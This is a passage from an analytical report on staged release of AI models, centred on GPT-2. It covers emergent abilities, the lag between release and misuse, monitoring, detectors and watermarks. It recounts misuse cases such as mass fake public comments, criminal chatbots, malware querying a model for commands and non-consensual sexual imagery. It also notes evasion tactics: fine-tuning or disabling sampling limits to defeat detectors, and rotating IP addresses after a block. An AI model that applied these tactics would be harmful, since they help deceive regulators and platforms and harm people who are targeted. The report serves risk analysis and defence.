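Chance also affects which abilities a model of a given size has. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues on models of the same size that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. On many tasks, some of the models succeeded reliably and others failed completely, and the share that succeeded rose with size. The 2026 study itself followed ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and also found that abilities appeared abruptly during training. In a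 staged release, the public usually sees only one model of each size, so another model of the same size might have managed a task that the released one cannot do.

Researchers have found ways to detect an ability before ordinary tests show it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a method called PassUntil, which can measure very low success rates and so track progress on a task that a small model almost always fails. Researchers also fine-tune small models on a task so that the ability appears earlier, then use the results to estimate when it will appear without fine-tuning. A developer can run both tests in-house before any release.

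*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergence as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which would be hard to attribute to how the models were scored. Staged release does not depend on the outcome of this debate, since even an improvement that is gradual in principle can surprise a developer that was measuring something else.

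### What GPT-2 could have revealed about GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, provides a test of how well GPT-2's staged release could show what much larger models would do. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the full GPT-2, and it made few-shot prompting popular. People usually had to fine-tune GPT-2 to make it reliably produce a particular kind of text, as OpenAI did for product reviews and CTEC did for propaganda. If a few examples in the prompt are enough, misuse takes much less skill.

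Wei and colleagues list the model size at which each few-shot ability first appeared. The smallest is 7.1 billion parameters, for recognising toxic comments, which is nearly five times the size of the full GPT-2. Three-digit addition appeared in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit addition at 175 billion. Researchers had given language models tasks in prompts before GPT-3, so GPT-2's users could have guessed that people would try this with a better model, but GPT-2's four versions could not have shown them which tasks would work.

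OpenAI designed the stages to inform its decisions about versions up to 1.5 billion parameters, not to predict GPT-3. But the differences in size are comparable. The smallest GPT-3 to manage three-digit addition was about nine times the size of the full GPT-2, which was itself 12 times the size of the version that OpenAI published in February. If a ninefold increase was enough for a new ability to appear, the February release could not rule out new abilities in the full model. The August version was half the full size, so the full model was much less likely to have abilities that version lacked.

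Even the developers of a large model can misjudge why it fails. Given only one example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training method, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without that change.

Size is also an imperfect guide to capability. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 stayed close to it, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A developer that releases several versions of one model in stages can avoid most of this problem by training them the same way. But it cannot assume that a small model from one family is safer than a larger one from another.

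### Staging by access

A developer that offers hosted access to its largest model before publishing the weights can study how people use that model directly, instead of extrapolating from a smaller one. But hosted use does not show what people do once they can alter the weights.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts do not. In one experiment that Wei and colleagues describe, fine-tuning models to write out their intermediate steps helped them add eight-digit numbers. This worked in models with as few as 40 million parameters, a third the size of the smallest GPT-2. OpenAI later used human feedback to fine-tune a model of 1.3 billion parameters, slightly smaller than the full GPT-2, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models. Using the original models through a hosted service, without fine-tuning, would not have shown either result.

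Altering the weights can also defeat defences. After OpenAI fine-tuned the full GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the simple detector's accuracy on text from the 40 likeliest words fell from 92.7% to 70.2%. Clark and colleagues attribute about half of the fall to the reviews being shorter than web pages, which leaves roughly 11 points for the other changes in the text. (The fall to 76% in OpenAI's report was for GPT-2 acting as its own detector, and that had scored only 82% to begin with.)

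Having the weights also lets users control how the model samples words, which a hosted service may not allow. In OpenAI's transfer tests, detectors were trained on text in which each word was sampled from the 40 most likely candidates. They were about 50% accurate on text sampled without that limit, no better than guessing, even when the full GPT-2 had generated both kinds of text. If a hosted service had always applied the limit, defenders could have collected its output for months and built a detector that seemed nearly perfect. After the weights were released, anyone could have evaded that detector by turning the limit off.

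## How long misuse takes to appear after a release

Even if a smaller version of a model is very similar to the next one, a developer can learn from its misuse only after that misuse happens. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model 77 days after the 774M version. Whether that was long enough depends on the onset lag, the time between a model's release and its misuse. In the cases that journalists and security researchers have documented since 2019, this lag ranges from about a day to about two years.

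### Attempts, documented cases and use at scale

Three events can count as the start of misuse. The first attempt is when someone first tries to use the model to cause harm, whether or not they succeed. The first documented case is when someone first publishes evidence of such use. Misuse at scale begins when many people are doing it, or when a few are doing it to many victims. These events can be months apart, and outsiders can usually date only the documented case.

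Between 26 and 30 October 2019, Harvard student Max Weiss used a program to submit 1,001 machine-written comments to a US government website that was collecting public views on a change to Idaho's Medicaid scheme. Input, a technology magazine, identifies the model that wrote them as GPT-2. His paper, *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* (2019), presents the experiment as a test of whether such consultations are vulnerable. According to the Harvard Gazette (2020), his comments made up 55% of all those submitted, and people he surveyed could not tell them from human ones. Weiss was not an expert programmer, and he ran the program on a laptop in his dorm room.

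Weiss started 67 days after OpenAI released the 774M version of GPT-2 and ten days before it released the full model. He published his paper in December, after OpenAI had made its decision. He meant the work as a demonstration and told the government agency which comments were his so that it could disregard them. Someone trying to influence the outcome would have kept quiet. Still, one student got GPT-2 working against a real target between the two releases, and a developer relying on published reports would have missed it.

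The documented lag between a model's release and its misuse is the sum of three periods: the time until somebody misuses the model, the time until somebody else notices, and the time until they publish the case and identify the model. The lag is at least as long as the time to first misuse and may be much longer. Identifying the model can be the hardest step because a phishing email, for example, contains no record of what wrote it.

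### Sexual imagery

The shortest documented lag is about 24 hours, the time hobbyists took to start making pornography with Wan 2.1, a video generator. Alibaba (2025) announced the release of the model's weights on Wednesday 26 February 2025. 404 Media's *Alibaba Releases Advanced Open Video Model, Immediately Becomes AI Porn Machine* dates the release to the Tuesday, probably because of the time difference between China and the United States. Hobbyists uploaded at least two versions fine-tuned for pornography to Civitai, a site for sharing modified models, where users downloaded each one hundreds of times.

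On the Wednesday, a member of a Telegram channel for non-consensual sexual imagery of real people shared a video made with Wan 2.1. The member thought the model handled complicated movement better than HunyuanVideo, an open Tencent model already popular in the channel. 404 Media documents pornography made within a day of the release and immediate interest from people who produce abusive imagery. It does not identify a victim or document the first abusive video of a real person.

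Mass misuse can begin within about two months of the release of a model's weights. 404 Media's *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos* describes a bot that used an open video model released the month before to make non-consensual sexual videos of real people. The bot gained 115,016 users in a few weeks.

Misuse of image generators had developed more slowly three years earlier. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who misused it for sexual imagery at first mostly targeted celebrities. In September, a technique called DreamBooth let users teach the model a person's appearance from three to five photographs, so anyone with a few pictures online could become a target. Communities dedicated to non-consensual imagery formed "within months", and programmers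 built applications that required no technical skill to use.

By September 2023, 13 months after the release, the websites of 34 services that made such images had more than 24 million visitors in a month, according to the research firm Graphika, cited by Kamachee and colleagues. Some of these services may have used other models. Reports involving generative AI to the US hotline for child sexual exploitation rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, a total that also includes offences such as using AI to write grooming guides. A developer watching Stable Diffusion for 77 days would have seen the earliest misuse but little of its eventual extent.

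### Text models

GPT-J is a language model with 6 billion parameters, four times as many as the full GPT-2. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, released it on 9 June 2021, according to noze's *GPT-NeoX and GPT-J*. Misuse first appeared either about one year or about two years later, depending on what counts as misuse.

The shorter figure comes from GPT-4chan, a version of GPT-J that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned on more than three years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" message board. Fortune (2022) reports that he ran ten bots that made 30,000 posts on the board over two 24-hour periods, a tenth of all its posts. Users took several days to realise they were dealing with a bot, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank*. Researchers were publicly criticising the project by 6 June 2022, 362 days after GPT-J's release.

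Some critics said that Kilcher's bots had already caused harm or were very likely to. According to The Gradient, Kilcher replied that nobody had documented any harm, and that people could do the same with GPT-2, the original GPT-J or even a simple text-matching rule. The case belongs in a record of when someone first used GPT-J to flood a forum with abusive text, but not in a count of proven injuries.

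The longer lag was for WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals. A user of a hacking forum advertised it on 28 June 2023, 749 days after GPT-J's release, according to the security company SOCRadar. Its creator, Rafael Morais, claimed to Krebs on Security (2023) that the service had run on GPT-J from the start and that about 200 people had paid for it. The lag is measured to an advertisement rather than a crime, and somebody may have used GPT-J privately for phishing long before.

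### Malware

In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, found malicious software that used a language model during an attack. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the team learned on 10 July of suspicious emails sent from compromised accounts in the name of ministry officials. An attachment installed LameHug, a program that collected information about the computer and copied documents from it. CERT-UA attributed the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services, according to SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025).

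The malware LameHug sent built-in written descriptions of tasks to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which returned one-line Windows commands for it to run. Willison (2024) wrote about the model's release on 12 November 2024, 240 days before the first report of LameHug. MITRE, which catalogues hacking techniques, records that LameHug reached the model through an API run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. The attackers therefore used hosted access, even though anyone could download the weights.

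A month later, the security firm ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the "first known AI-powered ransomware". Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to write its malicious scripts on the infected computer. OpenAI had released the weights earlier the same month, according to ITPro's *Security researchers have just identified what could be the first 'AI-powered' ransomware*. If PromptLock had been real, a serious crime would have followed the release in under a month.

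Two days later ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype, as NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work* explains. Researchers at the university had built it to show that a language model could carry out a complete attack. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the case as *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) but notes that nobody used the software maliciously. Counting the monitor's entries without reading them would therefore include a misuse that never happened.

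The table gives the lags for these cases. PromptLock has no lag because it was not misuse. The Weiss and Kilcher cases were demonstrations or stunts by people who identified themselves.

| Model and release of weights | What happened | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 774M, 20 August 2019 | Fake comments to a government website, 26 October 2019 (demonstration) | 67 days | *Deepfake Bot Submissions* |
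| GPT-J, 9 June 2021 | Bots flood a message board, by 6 June 2022 (stunt) | 362 days at most | noze; Fortune |
| GPT-J, 9 June 2021 | Advertisement for a criminal chatbot, 28 June 2023 | 749 days | noze; SOCRadar |
| Stable Diffusion, August 2022 | Communities making non-consensual sexual images | Months | Kamachee and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, 12 November 2024 | Espionage malware, reported 10 July 2025 | 240 days | Willison; The Hacker News |
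| Wan 2.1, 25 or 26 February 2025 | Pornography, and interest from makers of non-consensual imagery | About 1 day | 404 Media |
| gpt-oss-20b, August 2025 | PromptLock, a university prototype | None | NYU Tandon |

### What the list of cases leaves out

These cases are not a representative sample, because some kinds of misuse are much easier to find than others. People who make pornography with a new model upload the results and often name the model. Criminals have good reason to hide which model they use, and downloaded weights make that easy. Unit 42, a security research group, examined a newer criminal chatbot called WormGPT 4, whose makers will neither confirm nor deny that it runs on a fine-tuned model. Nobody can calculate a lag for it without knowing the underlying model. Part of the difference between pornography and crime in the table may therefore exist because outsiders find out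 about pornography sooner.

Other biases make lags look shorter than they are. A model released in June 2025 cannot have a documented lag of two years by October 2026, so the record does not yet include any misuse of recent models that takes that long to appear. Journalists are also more likely to write about misuse that starts within a day than about misuse that starts after 14 months.

Models that nobody misuses don't appear in the list. Kamachee and colleagues compared ten families of open video models by how often their names appeared in searches of general and sexual forums on Reddit. Wan 2 models accounted for 16% of the hits in the general forums and 40% in the sexual ones, while Mochi 1 accounted for 4% and 0.2%. Search hits are a rough measure of use, but they suggest that models of the same kind can differ greatly in how much people use them. A typical lag calculated only from models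 with known misuse would make the next release look more certain to be misused than it is.

These biases do not cancel out predictably, so the typical lag across releases could be longer or shorter than the lags in the table. In any individual case, the documented lag is an upper limit on the time to first use.

### Why some kinds of misuse start sooner

In the table, sexual imagery appears sooner than crime or espionage, which took between eight months and two years. Either the type of misuse or the type of model could explain this gap, because all the sexual imagery came from image and video models, while the crime and espionage involved models that write text or code. The pattern is less clear for harassment, because GPT-4chan came almost a year after GPT-J. The table includes no influence operations, which were one of OpenAI's main worries about GPT-2.

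Ease of use may affect how quickly misuse appears. With Stable Diffusion, the targets of misuse expanded from celebrities to private individuals as DreamBooth and simple applications reduced the work involved. 404 Media's *Chinese AI Video Generators Unleash a Flood of New Nonconsensual Porn* found the same kind of abuse on video services that lacked basic guardrails. But this evidence is mostly about widespread misuse. Wan 2.1's first misusers were hobbyists who could fine-tune a model themselves, and they needed only a day.

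Difficulty of use also cannot explain why misuse of text models took so long to appear. Within a week of GPT-J's release, Clark (2021), in *The scaling will continue until performance saturates*, linked to an API that let people try the model without downloading it. Two years earlier, Weiss had needed only a laptop and moderate programming skills to use GPT-2 against a government website. Others could have done the same soon afterwards, but any who did have escaped notice.

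A second possible cause is the work of fitting a model into an existing operation. Someone who makes pornography can generate a video and post it, but to use a language model for espionage, LameHug's developers also needed stolen email accounts, hijacked servers and a program that could run the model's answers without supervision. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists organisation, infrastructure, money and time horizon among the attributes that distinguish attackers, and all four could affect how soon a group adopts a new tool. But Zhang does not measure adoption times, and no account of LameHug records how much of the 240 days its developers spent building it.

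Sophos, a security company, read discussions on four criminal forums and found users who worried that code from language models would compromise their own security or trigger antivirus software. Faulty malware can expose a whole operation, while a failed pornographic video wastes a few minutes of its maker's time.

The strongest explanation may be that criminals already had cheaper alternatives. Weiss notes that in 2017 more than 21 million of the 22 million public comments on a US internet regulation were recognisably the work of search-and-replace programs, which swap words in a template. Anyone who wanted many comments already had a free method. GPT-2 could make each comment different and so harder to filter out, but that advantage is worth little if nobody is filtering. Sophos found that forum users said much the same about language models, calling them overrated and redundant.

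LameHug's commands for listing files and system details are short enough for an experienced attacker to write by hand. Qwen, Alibaba's model team, advertised the model LameHug used as equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o in coding, so the group behind LameHug also had hosted alternatives. Criminals who want an unrestricted chatbot can get around a hosted model's filters. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* describes one criminal service built on Mixtral, an open-weight model, and another built on Grok, a hosted model.

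Kamachee and colleagues explain that before 2022, making convincing fake sexual imagery took considerable skill with Photoshop or with unreliable earlier AI models. Stable Diffusion and its add-ons saved so much work that people had a strong reason to switch at once. Wan 2.1 was a smaller improvement, but it reached communities that already knew how to use open video models and could switch to a new one in a day.

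WormGPT suggests that the delay also depends on when criminals learn what language models can do. SOCRadar describes it as a response to ChatGPT, which criminals had been able to try for months but which refused many of their requests. GPT-J had no such restrictions and had been available since 2021, but few criminals had reason to look for it before ChatGPT. The 749-day delay may therefore have had more to do with late demand for a criminal chatbot than with the time needed to build one.

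The misuses OpenAI feared from GPT-2, such as spam, phishing and faked posts, all had cheap alternatives in 2019 and had to fit into larger operations. The cases above suggest that misuses of this kind take longer to appear.

### How much a window can catch

A simple model shows how the length of a window and the onset lag interact. Let w be the length of the window and m the median onset lag, the time by which half of all misuses of a given kind have begun. Suppose that misuse which has not yet started is equally likely to start on any day. Half the cases then remain after time m, a quarter after 2m and an eighth after 3m. After time w the share remaining is 2^(−w/m), so the share that has begun is:

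F = 1 − 2^(−w/m)

The table applies this to the 77 days before OpenAI released the full GPT-2, and to the 264 days between the release of the smallest version and the full one.

| Median onset lag | Begun within 77 days | Begun within 264 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 month (30 days) | 83% | over 99% |
| 3 months (90 days) | 45% | 87% |
| 8 months (240 days) | 20% | 53% |
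| 2 years (730 days) | 7% | 22% |

OpenAI's last window was long enough to observe misuse that appears after a median of one week, but far too short for misuse that takes a median of two years. The longer period in the right-hand column helps only with misuse that was possible using the smallest version.

By the same formula, a developer who wants a 90% chance that misuse begins within the window needs a window 3.3 times the median lag. That is 23 days for a median of one week, about 26 months for a median of eight months, and more than six and a half years for a median of two years. Few developers would wait that long for evidence about organised crime, although they could wait three weeks for evidence about pornography.

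Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It allows misuse to begin on the first day, but a criminal group may need time to learn about the released model, fine-tune it and build software around it. If this takes at least 60 days and the median lag is still 240 days, misuse can begin only in the last 17 days of the 77-day window, and the share that begins within the window drops from 20% to about 6%. For sexual imagery, the 20% figure is probably too low, because enthusiasts try a new model immediately and the daily chance of misuse is highest at the start.

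The timing model also assumes that misuse will happen eventually. If there is only a 50% chance that anyone ever uses the released model for phishing, the chance that phishing begins within the window is half of F. F covers only the start of misuse, not its detection. OpenAI's finding of no strong evidence of misuse in November 2019 depended on both whether misuse had started and whether anyone had detected it.

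How soon the first case of misuse appears depends heavily on how many people might misuse the model. If 100 people act independently and each has a median lag of 100 days, the median time until the first of them starts is one day. Pornography may appear quickly partly because so many people want to make it, even if each of them takes weeks to start. Few groups run espionage campaigns, so the first case of espionage takes longer to appear. The time to the first case is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous a model is or how hard it is to misuse.

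The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows the median lag, m, for the misuses that matter most. LameHug's lag of 240 days is a single observation, which under the model's assumptions is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a median anywhere from 45 days to 18 years. The chance that such misuse begins within a 77-day window could therefore be as high as 69% or lower than 1%.

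## What monitoring for misuse found, and what finding none means

If misuse begins within a window, the developer still has to notice it before the window closes. In 2019 OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 mainly by reading what people wrote about the model online. It found some discussion of misuse and a few plans, but no attacks.

### What OpenAI watched

Solaiman and colleagues describe monitoring public forums and websites with a record of promoting disinformation or organising hate movements. People who run online abuse campaigns often coordinate them in the open, so OpenAI expected interest in a new tool to show up there.

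The report sorts potential misusers into three tiers. The lowest is people with little skill or money, who may be ideologically motivated or just curious. The middle tier is people with moderate programming skills who could build a malicious product, such as a web spam tool. The highest is advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those that work for states. OpenAI thought the two lower tiers were easier to observe and admitted that the highest was very hard to monitor.

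Reading public forums also misses private chat groups and closed criminal markets. The sites OpenAI chose were better for detecting some of the misuses it worried about than others, since a business that sells fake reviews has no reason to discuss its plans on a hate forum. OpenAI did not publish a list of the sites it watched or the terms it searched for, so outsiders cannot estimate how much misuse it would have missed.

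### What it found

People discussed misusing GPT-2, but the discussion had declined by mid-May 2019. OpenAI attributed the early interest to press coverage of the February announcement. The people involved showed little understanding of machine learning, and later checks found no sign that they had the resources to carry out an attack. OpenAI found a few explicit public plans for misuse, but no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code and no large-scale misuse. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

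In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no code, documentation or instances of misuse. OpenAI also acknowledged that it "cannot be aware of all threats".

When monitoring finds no misuse, the exact wording of that null finding matters. In August, MIT Technology Review wrote that OpenAI had not yet found "any attempts of malicious use". That is close to the conclusion of OpenAI's report, but it omits the explicit plans and the limits on what OpenAI could see.

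Discussion of misuse may decline because people lose interest or because those serious about it move to private channels. The governments' experiments may have been defensive, but they show that states were already using the model, and OpenAI could barely observe what states did.

### Why a developer cannot log downloaded weights

A user who downloads a model's weights can run the model on their own computer without contacting the developer. The hosting site can count downloads, but the count does not show whether a user is a student or a spammer, and it misses copies that users pass to one another. A developer could add code that reports how people use the model, but any user could delete that code.

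*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists this lack of central monitoring among the main reasons the risks of open-weight models are hard to manage.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 shows how much more a developer learns from hosted access. The company began offering the model through an API in June 2020, and by March 2022 it had caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3, according to *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Its rules and detection systems were originally aimed at risks such as misleading political content, but much of the misuse it caught was of other kinds, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

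OpenAI had also expected long texts to be the main danger, because people in earlier influence operations had written long misleading articles by hand. It limited how much text the model could produce at once. A pilot study showed that the limit had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater risk.

This shows that OpenAI's expectations were still partly wrong after the GPT-2 release, and a developer without logs has to rely on its expectations to decide where to look for misuse. People may not have misused GPT-2 in the same ways in 2019, because GPT-3 was far more capable and a hosted service is easier to use than a file of weights.

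### Scanning the web for machine-written text

A developer could instead search for the model's output. OpenAI's best detector was right about 95% of the time on a test in which half the passages came from GPT-2. Suppose it is equally accurate on human and machine-written text, and somebody runs it on 10,000 texts from the web, of which 1% are machine-written. It would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written texts, but also 495 of the 9,900 human-written ones, so only about 16% of the flagged texts would be machine-written.

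The table repeats the calculation for more accurate detectors.

| Accuracy on both kinds of text | Machine-written texts caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 99% | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 100 | 10 | 91% |
| 99.99% | about 100 | 1 | 99% |

In August OpenAI wrote that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate to be used in practice. Its own research had reached only the low to mid 90s in percent accuracy, and fine-tuning the model lowered that. Detection was also harder on short texts. Solaiman and colleagues' detector passed roughly 90% only once a text reached about 70 words, which is longer than many social media posts.

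Even a perfect detector would identify only machine-written text, not misuse. People also used GPT-2 for fiction, jokes and autocompletion, so someone would still have to read each flagged text and work out what the user was trying to do.

OpenAI concluded that a detector needed support from human judgement, public education and metadata. Metadata means information about a text other than its words, such as how long the author took to write it or how many accounts share an internet address. The platform where the text appears has that information, but the model's developer usually does not.

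### A thousand comments to Medicaid

An experiment that Max Weiss ran in the last days before the full release tests what this kind of monitoring would miss. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he downloaded 18,896 public comments on earlier Medicaid proposals in 17 states, removed duplicates, and replaced the names of states, cities and governors with their Idaho equivalents. He then fine-tuned the 124M version of GPT-2 on these comments, using code that the programmer Max Woolf had made public.

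The fine-tuned model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant. A second program then submitted comments one at a time through the government's website, waiting a random time between them. The site had received 1,810 comments by the end of the consultation, and more than half were Weiss's.

The 108 people in his survey who passed a preliminary test correctly identified the source of a comment 49.63% of the time. They attributed 31% of the machine-written comments and 33% of the human-written comments to a bot.

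Weiss used the smallest version, so the lag was 254 days, not the 67 counted from the August release. His experiment also shows that each window tests every version already public, not just the latest.

Forum monitoring was unlikely to find Weiss, because he did not need to recruit anyone or use malicious code. Woolf's ordinary fine-tuning code was enough. OpenAI's finding that nobody had shared malicious code is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, since code written for harmless purposes is often all someone needs to misuse a general-purpose model.

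The only defence that reacted was at the website receiving the comments, which appeared to block an internet address after it had submitted 897 of them. Weiss's program switched to 20 addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt and submitted the remaining 104 without trouble. He does not know whether the agency or a company that delivered its web pages imposed the block. The block was probably a response to the volume of traffic, which does not show what model produced the comments.

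Weiss told the agency about the experiment on 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed. OpenAI released the full model the next day, so it could have learned of the case before the release only if Weiss or the agency had contacted it immediately.

A detector would have been more useful here than on the web as a whole, because machine-written comments were so common. At 95% accuracy it would have flagged about 951 of Weiss's comments and 40 of the 809 others, so 96% of its flags would have been correct. That accuracy is optimistic for short comments from a fine-tuned model. Even a detector that was right only 70% of the time would have flagged about 944 of the 1,810 comments, compared with about 543 if people had written them all. If the agency had had a reason to run such a detector, and had known how often it wrongly flagged human-written comments, it could have noticed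 the excess, though it could not have said which comments were fake.

Researchers could identify the template-written comments in the 2017 internet consultation by their recurring phrases, a clue that is missing from text written by GPT-2. This is a problem for the third premise whenever a language model's advantage over older methods is that its text is harder to recognise, because the misuse it adds is then also harder to detect.

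Weiss's demonstration shows that someone could use GPT-2 against a real target for less than $100 without leaving any trace in the places OpenAI was watching. It does not show that hidden misuse was taking place in 2019.

### How far a null finding should change a developer's mind

Bayes' rule gives the effect of a null finding on a developer's beliefs. Let p be the chance, before monitoring, that misuse of a certain kind is coming. Let F be the chance that such misuse, if it is coming, begins within the window, and d the detection probability. If misuse is coming, the developer sees it in time with probability F × d and sees nothing with probability 1 − Fd. If none is coming, the developer certainly sees nothing. After a null finding, the chance that misuse is coming is:

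p(1 − Fd) / (1 − pFd)

Suppose a developer initially estimates a 50% chance of misuse. If F is 0.07 and d is 0.3, the chance of seeing misuse in time is 0.021, and finding none lowers the estimate to 49.5%. If F is 1 and d is 0.9, finding none lowers it to 9%.

The table gives the result for several kinds of misuse. The values of F are for OpenAI's last window of 77 days, and depend on how long each kind of misuse usually takes to begin. The values of d are illustrative, because nobody has measured the probability of detecting any kind of GPT-2 misuse.

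| Median onset lag | F | Estimate after a null finding, d = 0.3 | Estimate after a null finding, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | over 0.99 | 41% | 9% |
| 3 months | 0.45 | 46% | 37% |
| 8 months | 0.20 | 48% | 45% |
| 2 years | 0.07 | 49.5% | 48% |

For slow misuse, better monitoring hardly helps. Even a developer certain to notice everything would still be at 48% after 77 days if the median lag were two years, because so little would have begun. A longer window does not make up for poor monitoring either. If d stays at 0.3, the estimate never falls below 41%, however long the developer waits. (Waiting may raise d as well, since outsiders have more time to notice and publish a case.)

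A null finding multiplies the odds that misuse is coming by 1 − Fd, whatever the odds were before, so a weak test changes any starting estimate very little. With F at 0.07 and d at 0.3, a developer that began with a 10% estimate of the probability of misuse would end at 9.8%. In such a case, OpenAI's finding could support a release only if OpenAI had already thought the risk was low.

OpenAI's failure to find misuse is much better evidence against widespread misuse than against a single campaign. Suppose 100 groups would misuse the model independently, each with the same 0.021 chance of being seen within the window. The chance of seeing none of them is 0.979 to the power of 100, or about 12%, so a null finding would lower a 50% estimate of the probability of such widespread misuse to about 11%.

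That holds only if each group's chance of escaping notice is independent of the others'. If all 100 organise in private channels that the developer never reads, monitoring will miss all of them.

### Unskilled misusers

The best defence of OpenAI's finding is that it was evidence about unskilled people; OpenAI never claimed to have ruled out misuse by states. Unskilled people can act quickly because they have no large operation to fit the model into, and many of them talk about their plans in public. There are also a lot of them. If 50 people independently try something and OpenAI has a 5% chance of noticing each one, it has a 92% chance of noticing at least one. OpenAI looked where such people gather and saw talk of misuse from people who did not seem able to carry it out.

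This was useful to know. If releasing the smaller versions had led to widespread amateur abuse, OpenAI would probably have seen signs of it and would have had a strong reason to hold back the full model.

Weiss's case weakens the part of the argument that relies on lack of skill. In Harvard Gazette's *How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)* (2020), he calls himself "a very novice coder" who had managed by searching Google. But he had taken a programming class and done several projects, so he falls somewhere between OpenAI's two lower tiers. Even so, a motivated student was able to cross the gap between those tiers.

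Unskilled people can also rely on other people's skill. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, divides potential misusers into four tiers and stresses how they interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which ordinary users then run without modifying it themselves. A finding that amateurs are not misusing a model may therefore stop being true as soon as somebody releases a version they can easily misuse. OpenAI's search for shared malicious code was a reasonable attempt to catch that step, but it covered only public sharing.

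### What tracing tools add

Since 2019, researchers have developed ways of tracing open-weight models and what people make from them. Detecting misuse requires that somebody notices the harm, that somebody identifies the model behind it, and that the news reaches the developer before the decision. If each step had a one in two chance, the detection probability, d, would be one in eight. Tracing tools mainly improve the second step, and making identification certain would raise d to one in four.

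One family of tools hides a watermark, a statistical pattern that a test can recognise later. Some watermarks slightly change how the software picks each word, but users of downloaded weights can run their own software and leave that step out. More durable watermarks are built into the weights. According to Casper and colleagues, tests have found that current ones can become undetectable after common changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, merging it with another model, or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely to save memory). Weiss fine-tuned GPT-2 before he generated anything, so a watermark could have identified his comments only if it survived the fine-tuning.

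A second group of methods, called heritage inference, works out which model another one descends from. Some reconstruct a family tree from the weights alone, and others test statistically whether two models were trained independently. Comparing two models takes little computing, but mapping everything on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may arrive each day. Existing methods also work poorly on models merged from several parents, models trained on another model's output, and models whose origin someone has deliberately hidden.

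Most of these methods need the weights of the suspect model, which a criminal service does not hand over. Casper and colleagues mention one recent method that needs only the model's behaviour. If it proves reliable, investigators could apply it to services such as WormGPT 4, whose makers will not say which model they use. It would be less help with a phishing email, where the investigator has a few paragraphs of text and cannot query the model.

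Few developers report using tools to trace a model's origin or spread. Casper and colleagues found no mention of such tools when they examined the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, along with several image and video generators often used for deepfakes. The developers may have used these tools without reporting it, but a developer that releases weights without a watermark cannot add one to copies people have already downloaded.

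Tse and colleagues accept that people can defeat both watermarks and heritage inference with some effort, but still recommend both because they make anonymous misuse harder and help attribute harm. That is useful to an investigator who has found a suspicious model and has months to examine it. A developer with a 77-day window also needs the investigator to start early.

The framework also suggests indirect signals that do not require tracing. A developer can watch how people abuse comparable hosted models, check altered versions of its own model that people upload publicly, and exchange warnings with other developers. These signals can show which kinds of misuse are becoming common, and might have alerted OpenAI to medical spam sooner, but they cannot show how much misuse comes from a particular set of downloaded weights.

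Platforms that host open-weight models can sometimes see more than the developer. Hugging Face, for example, could log the requests that the LameHug malware sent through its API. Tse and colleagues regard platforms as one of the main remaining places where anyone can check who users are and monitor what they do. But a platform can monitor only what people upload or run there, and LameHug's makers could have avoided Hugging Face by running the weights on their own server.

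## Whether holding weights back kept the capability from anyone

A developer that learns little between release stages may still protect people by waiting, as long as nobody else publishes an equivalent model in the meantime. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and withheld the full version's weights for 264 days, but two students published a copy of the same size online after about 190 days.

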